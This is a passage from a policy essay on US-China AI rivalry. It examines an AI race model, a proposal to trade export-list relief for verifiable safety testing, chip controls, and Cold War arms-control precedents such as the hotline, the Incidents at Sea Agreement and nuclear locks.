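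In the model, Anthropic's argument that a wide lead allows caution also has a problem. The leader's safety depends on the team in second place, and in Anthropic's preferred scenario all the leading laboratories are American. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the model can easily be changed to let it vary. If another American company is 0.1 behind and its enmity is only 0.2, the leader's safety can't exceed 0.5, however far behind the Chinese laboratories are. For a lead over China to allow more caution than that, American companies would also have to stop rushing to beat each other.

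Ding cites the same paper against Anthropic, but the passage that ChinAI quotes doesn't support the point. It is about how adding teams affects the danger when each team knows only its own capability. The model's result on the size of the lead supports Anthropic's position, as long as enmity stays the same. Ding could have instead cited the model's finding that more enmity never makes the race safer.

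Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Real laboratories know at least something about their own strength, so the more useful question for safety talks is whether they should learn about their rival's. With two teams, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity of 0.5, the paper's formulas give a 56 percent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. But if enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, knowing both raises the chance from 33 to 42 percent. Talks about how to test models would carry less of this risk than talks about how strong each side's unreleased models are.

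The model leaves out much of what the two governments are arguing about:

- It contains no treaty. It predicts how careful the leader would be without one, which doesn't tell us whether two governments would sign. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that friendlier teams could agree to be safer than the race would otherwise allow.
- Capability is a matter of luck, so the model can't show how much a chip rule would widen the gap. It can't show how much the rule would increase enmity either, and nobody has measured that.
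- Only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a follower could release an open-weight model that helps someone make a biological weapon.
- Precautions only slow a team down, although some alignment methods also make a model more useful.
- The follower can't attack the leader's data centres, steal its model or invade Taiwan.

The model is therefore most useful for checking arguments based on only the gap or only hostility. It doesn't show which of the two factors the controls have changed more.

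### Relief in exchange for safety

The US government could also offer to lift some restrictions if China took safety measures that outsiders could check. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin suggested starting with a pilot that would remove a few companies that aren't militarily sensitive from US restriction lists (Graylin and colleagues). The removal would come with conditions, which Washington could enforce by putting the companies back on the lists. He would combine this with a common vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of safety tests that both countries recognise.

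Graylin doesn't spell out the conditions, but Washington might take a company off the list for a year if it ran the agreed tests on each new model before release, published the results and reported serious incidents. If the company released the weights, British or Singaporean testers could repeat the tests to check the results without entering a Chinese data centre. They couldn't check models that the company kept to itself, though.

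Graylin acknowledges two objections. Sceptics say that delisting would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill, and that joint standards might lend respectability to censorship because Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with controlling information. He agrees with them about Beijing's motives but disagrees about the consequences. He argues that the arrangement should be judged by whether it improves on the present situation and gives the United States something new to verify.

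His answer works better for delisting than it would for chips. A delisted company would still need a licence for the most advanced chips, and would mainly regain easier access to ordinary American goods and foreign partners. The worry about censorship is also manageable if the joint tests cover only weapons, hacking and loss of control.

A harder problem is that the Commerce Department listed companies such as Zhipu for allegedly helping the Chinese military. Good safety tests don't make that accusation less serious if it is true, and a company shouldn't have to earn its removal from the list if the accusation is false. Choosing companies that aren't militarily sensitive avoids this dilemma but may exclude some of the developers whose models most need testing.

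Graylin considers American politics a bigger obstacle than any of this. He thinks the United States lacks both the officials to run such an arrangement and a political coalition to sustain it. Such a coalition looked even less likely by November, when MacCarthy reported that House leaders of both parties supported tighter limits on chip exports to China. A Chinese company would have little reason to change its testing for a concession that Congress might soon reverse.

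Chips would be a larger concession, but Chatham House doubts in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chip controls give Washington lasting leverage. Smuggling weakens the controls, more efficient methods reduce the need for computing power, and countries can gain a lot by using smaller models widely. The paper doesn't discuss trading chips for safety measures, but if it is right, an offer of chips will be worth less each year. That is a reason either to drop the idea or to make the trade soon.

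Beijing's attitude to trading chips for safety is unclear. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance calls chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. But it also says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market, and such a trade would attach even more conditions. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai doesn't expect advanced chips to become an area of cooperation soon, but still sees room for work on safety tests and incident reports. So at least one prominent Chinese supporter of dialogue isn't making access to chips a condition for cooperation on safety.

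McGuire rejects any such trade. He fears that China would use the chips to catch up, and that the United States could only hope China kept its promises. The timing supports his view because Beijing could stop cooperating at any time, while Washington can't recall chips once they are in China. Rented chips would be safer to trade because the provider can switch them off, but the November rule has just made chips harder to rent.

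MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose a trade, even though they dislike the controls. They think McGuire is wrong to treat the dialogue as a form of arms control. In their view, experts from the two governments should share what they know about testing and safeguards, and each country should adopt whatever it finds useful without waiting for the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "AI safety in parallel".

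Neither government can easily use such an exchange as leverage, since neither promises anything in return for chips or delisting. It should also survive new controls better than a bargain would. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president affirmed a policy that his country had its own reasons to follow. But parallel action is unlikely to produce restraint that neither country wants to exercise alone. If each government would delay a dangerous model only on condition that the other did the same, they would have to negotiate.

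### Cold War precedents

McGuire's main historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. He says American and Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the crisis. In 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders are less interested in arms control partly because they never went through such a crisis.

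The example supports McGuire's claim that fear can lead to agreement, but it only weakly supports maximum pressure. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union both before and after the crisis, so its lead alone hadn't been enough to bring about an agreement. The crisis changed the situation in October 1962 by bringing both governments close to nuclear war. That fits waiting for a shock, which McGuire rejects, better than the maximum pressure he recommends.

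The agreements of 1963 also left both countries free to build more weapons and keep testing underground, which they did. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in May 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If McGuire were right that a wide American lead is the best condition for limits, those limits should have come a decade earlier. This is only one case, though, and catching up was expensive for the Soviet Union and made the world more dangerous.

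Technology controls don't necessarily rule out serious agreements. As Chatham House notes, the United States restricted exports of early semiconductors during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union still signed such agreements. But the controls may be a bigger grievance now, because leading Chinese AI laboratories rely on Nvidia in a way that the Soviet missile programme didn't rely on American suppliers.

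Graylin prefers another agreement from May 1972. Soviet and American warships had been following and harassing each other, and their governments feared that a collision could start a fight. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks. Graylin emphasizes that the two countries expected to remain adversaries.

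This naval agreement is a good precedent for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. It is a weaker precedent for limits on AI, because it didn't restrict the size or power of either navy. AI incidents will also be harder to handle, since investigators may need weeks to trace an AI agent, whereas a captain can usually see which country a warship belongs to.

China's record with this type of agreement is mixed. The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, but in August 2022 Beijing cancelled the regular meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. A channel meant to prevent accidents stopped working normally when tension was high. The new AI channel could fail in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

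The third precedent is the sharing of permissive action links, locks that keep anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. It didn't reach similar arrangements with China or Pakistan, although circumstances seemed to favour them, and RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. This supports keeping experts in touch even when relations are bad, and not using the Entity List in ways that discourage them from talking.

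Supporters of cooperation often cite this history. In ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro compares it to joint research and testing of AI systems. Siddiqui and colleagues use Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can work together on a technology they are competing over. McGuire replies that the superpowers never helped each other build nuclear weapons. Both points are true because a lock makes a weapon easier to control without making it more powerful.

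AI safety methods are harder to separate from capability, as tests of hacking skill show. RAND adds that training a model on human ratings can make it follow the Communist Party's values as easily as democratic ones. It also says that a few discoveries about how models work inside have inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. Even nuclear locks carried a similar risk. American officials worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them. RAND therefore thinks it safer to start with incident reporting and risk management, where the United States could also learn from China, whose AI regulations already require companies to report some incidents.

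The precedent of nuclear locks fits safety methods much better than it fits chips, because an H200 adds directly to what its owner can build, as a shipment of uranium would have. The precedent therefore supports sharing some safety knowledge with a rival while continuing to restrict its supplies, but it gives little support to trading chips for safety.
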